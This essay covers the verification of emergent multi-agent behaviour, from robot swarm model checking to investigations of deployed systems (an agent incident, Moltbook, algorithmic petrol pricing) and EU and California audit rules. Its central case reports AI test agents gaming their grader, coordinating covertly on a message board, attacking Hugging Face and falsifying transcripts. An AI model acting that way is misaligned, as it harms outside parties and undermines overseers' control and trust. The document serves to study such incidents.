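A proof about a model applies to a real swarm only where the two behave alike. In the alpha algorithm's counterexample, the lone robot follows the others in a straight line at exactly the same speed forever. Real robots drift, so the lone robot might eventually meet the group by accident. The model also lets robots share a square, while real ones collide, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that their result assumes the robots have no way of avoiding collisions. A real swarm could therefore have a property that the model lacks, or the reverse.

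Timing causes similar problems. The developers of the agricultural robot had difficulty modelling the robot and the people around it in PRISM, because each acts at its own pace and the model needed a common clock. A more detailed model would be more realistic but have more states to search, so engineers have to choose which details to include before they know which ones cause failures.

Designing the system and its proof together can reduce the gap. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a trend towards generating a robot's controller automatically from a formal specification, so that the controller satisfies the specification by construction. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a survey, also notes the use of this method. This method still relies on a model of the robot's surroundings, and it makes the wording of the specification even more important.

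For example, a swarm that never moves satisfies both cloakroom requirements. The robots start in the deposit area, where they may stand still indefinitely, so they keep clear of the fire exit and none is stationary outside the delivery area. A program that generated controllers from these requirements alone could therefore return one that does nothing. Also requiring every carrier to eventually reach the deposit area would rule this out.

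Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) set a harder standard, that a swarm should do its task without any undesirable behaviour. Nobody can list every such behaviour in advance, but engineers can partly avoid this problem by describing the harm instead of its causes. For example, a rule that no robot may enter the red zone covers every way of getting there, including ones nobody has thought of.

This works only for harms that someone has described. The red zone is meant to keep the fire exit clear, but the requirement covers only robots. If a robot left a carrier in the zone and drove away, the cameras would record the zone as empty while the carrier blocked the exit.

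## Observations and audits of deployed systems

When learned systems organise themselves outside an experiment, investigators have to use whatever records exist, whereas the cloakroom researchers chose in advance what their cameras would record. Investigators can also seldom rerun events with one thing changed. Both constraints have limited what they could learn about petrol stations that set prices with software, a social network for AI agents, and a group of AI agents that attacked a company.

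### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 began leaving one another messages on an improvised board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out the investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models.

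They had two sets of records. One was a copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and together they made up roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of an agent's actions and written reasoning, often many millions of tokens long.

An estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks had no solution of the required kind. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the program that would grade their work, and they shared what they found with each other. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

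The investigators matched messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them to work out who did what. One agent, PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace a redacted part of the name), took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Nobody designed this agent to direct the others, so a group can start without a controlling module and still develop something that does the same job.

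The records also show how a convention spread. On July 9 an agent created a separate mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently independently, and its mailbox slowly filled. Later, an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use "this new convention", and created its own. The investigators could see what an agent read just before it copied the idea and what it wrote about it, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues, in the naming game, had to infer from agents' choices why they copied one another.

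Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for unknown reasons. All eleven agents that the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then, and activity fell sharply. This resembles an ablation, but many ordinary agents stopped too, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Testing whether the group depended on its coordinators would take at least two reruns, one without the coordinators and one without an equal number of other agents.

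### Inferring a motive

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI analyst read their transcripts and tagged every reason it found:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
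| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags hardly separate the two explanations, with 97 agents in one row and 89 in the next. The analyst also chose one main reason for each agent: the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. This split favours the investigators' conclusion, but they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the tags closely. Agents that joined at the peak may have had different reasons from those that began the attack. An agent's written reason may also not be the cause of its choice, a problem that also arose in Riedl's guessing game.

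The AI analyst is another source of doubt. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents they were investigating. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying but are not confident they would have noticed one. They relied on it because three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days.

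The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that agents altered while testing ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious alterations, but they point out that better ones would have been harder to find.

### How complete the records were

At first, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could trace only three of 15 random messages about the attack to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the new set.

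The investigators conclude that the agents in the set account for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as 94.6%. But the set is clearly close to complete, unlike the first one, and they learned this only because they could compare the transcripts with a separate record of the messages.

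OpenAI controlled what the investigators saw. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they were aware of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders.

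A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the United States. The criticism is fair on editorial control. OpenAI did give the investigators more data each time they showed that their data was incomplete, but it was not obliged to.

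### What only a rerun could settle

The July board looks like spontaneous order, but the agents may have learned in training that looking for messages is useful, which Krakauer and colleagues would call "knowledge-in" emergence. OpenAI's technical report describes agents leaving notes for one another during training in May, and says that the main research model was trained while an earlier board existed. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

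There is also no comparison group, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but the transcripts cover only those that used the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The board may have led them to join, or agents inclined to cheat may have been more likely to find it. Transcripts of agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board would help distinguish these explanations. The clearest test would be to rerun the same tasks in a secure copy of the environment, with and without a board.

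Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. They add that some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goals, and that measuring how difficult each milestone was would take more experiments. Those experiments need the research model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

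The agents' activity was recorded, but nobody was watching for them to organise, and the right people did not understand the records in time. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed message-board activity around May 26, and that staff responding to an alert on June 27 linked it to an improvised board but decided that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages while dealing with an outage in early July.

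### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Anyone could collect its posts, comments and votes, so outside researchers could study it without a company's permission. But they could not see the instructions people had given their agents, or the agents' reasoning before they posted.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. It reports many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities, along with some distinctive patterns. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which attention was far more uneven than is usual among people, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of all upvotes.

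Such regularities are weak evidence of social behaviour, because simple processes produce them. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed that if newcomers to a network tend to link to members that already have many links, a few members end up with most of the links. If Moltbook shows popular posts first and agents vote on what they see, votes will concentrate on a few posts in the same way, even if no agent responds to another as a social partner. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) therefore examines whether agents hold sustained, responsive exchanges. It concludes that Moltbook is either a thin imitation of human social media or a form of social behaviour quite unlike that of humans.

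The result can also depend on how researchers define a link. Two agents might count as connected because they commented under the same post, or only if one replied to the other. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) analyses the two kinds of network separately. This is sensible because the first kind can make agents that never replied to each other look like a community.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month. It reports that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms on others. The claim about social rewards is causal, and records alone can't establish it. An agent might change its style after a popular post because the votes influenced it, or because its owner saw the votes and rewrote its instructions. In 2013, researchers settled a similar question about people by giving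 randomly chosen comments on a news site one extra upvote, which raised their final scores by about 25% on average. The same experiment on Moltbook would show whether votes change what agents do next, but not whether an owner had stepped in.

### Separating agents from their owners

Human steering is the hardest problem in studying Moltbook. A post under an agent's name does not prove that an agent decided to write it. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents register with an access key, and linking them to a human operator is optional. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed database of such keys, titled in part "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that there are no human users in the loop.

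Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used timing to distinguish agents posting on their own from agents prompted by people. OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents, wakes each one at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, and human prompts will disturb that rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.3.

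Li traced six episodes on Moltbook that had attracted wide attention, including agents apparently founding a religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement, and the evidence on the other three was mixed or too thin. This is good reason to doubt the most dramatic stories about the platform.

The method is less useful for confirming that order arose spontaneously. An owner can write "start a religion" into an agent's standing instructions, and the agent will then post at regular intervals without further input. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only in response to certain content will have irregular timing even without human intervention. Researchers would need the agents' instructions to resolve such cases, but thousands of separate owners hold them. It would be easier to test whether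 a norm arises without steering by starting a new population with known instructions, as the laboratory studies did.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Laboratory studies found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2020) looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the study had detailed price histories for the whole country. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but the data did not show which stations used it.

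The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from their pricing behaviour. Software should make a station change its prices more often and in smaller steps, and respond faster to its rivals. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly at about the same time.

A station might buy the software when it already expects higher profits, so simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading. The study therefore used the decisions of each brand's headquarters as an instrument, a source of variation that affects adoption but should not otherwise affect a station's margin. If a brand introduces the software across its network, a station's adoption probably has little to do with local conditions.

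They estimated that adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. The most informative results come from areas with two stations:

| Stations using the software | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | 28% higher |

If the software only helped stations respond to demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. Where both stations adopted the software, the rise also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other.

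The instrument is imperfect because a brand that buys pricing software may change other things at the same time, such as its general approach to competition, which could raise margins on its own. Adoption is inferred from pricing behaviour, which creates another risk. If two stations ended a price war without any software, their pricing might shift abruptly and their margins rise, and the method could wrongly count this as adoption. Using headquarters' decisions reduces this risk but does not remove it.

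The estimates are stronger evidence of an effect on competition than of learned collusion. Nobody outside the companies could force a price cut at a petrol station, as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulations, or inspect the software to see whether it would retaliate.

The 2024 version of the German study reports that where three stations compete, margins rise only if all three adopt algorithmic pricing. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* studies online retailers that update their prices at different speeds. A slow retailer that expects a fast one to undercut it immediately has little reason to cut prices, so prices can stay high without collusion. This explanation fits the German results poorly, since it predicts higher margins when only one of two stations has the faster system, which the German study did not find.

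Musolff (2022) had better records for sellers on Amazon, because a pricing software company provided data. Some sellers' programs regularly raised their prices, often at night, and prompted rivals' programs to follow. People had chosen the rules these programs followed, so the programs had not learned to set high prices as those in the laboratory studies had. Someone with only price records could easily have missed this difference, which matters for deciding who is responsible.

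### What audit duties reach

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Each duty falls on one provider and concerns that provider's models. None of them mentions what many copies of a model, or models from several companies, might do together.

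The rules can still cover some interactions. The Act's preamble lists "the effects of interaction and tool use" among the risks that deserve attention. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers may follow to show that they comply. The code includes collusion and failed coordination with other AI systems among the tendencies to consider, so a provider that follows it should examine how its model behaves in groups. AERoS goes further and sets requirements for the whole swarm.

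The three cases fall largely outside these duties. The Act exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model that drove the July attack. On Moltbook, a provider could test its own model, but no provider is responsible for what agents built on different companies' models do together. Software that only sets petrol prices is not a general-purpose model. European competition law covers petrol stations, but it prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms, and two programs that separately learn not to undercut each other may involve neither.

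California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it does not require an outside audit. It defines those incidents in terms of a single model, and most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The state has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, a lawsuit leads to scrutiny of a group of agents only after something has gone wrong.

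OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. As ITPro describes them, none of these tasks is specifically about agents acting together, though METR's could include it. The agreements provide access to saved copies of models where an evaluation needs them, which the July investigators lacked. With copies from different stages of training, an evaluator could give each the same impossible task in a secure environment and see at which stage the agents began leaving messages for one another.
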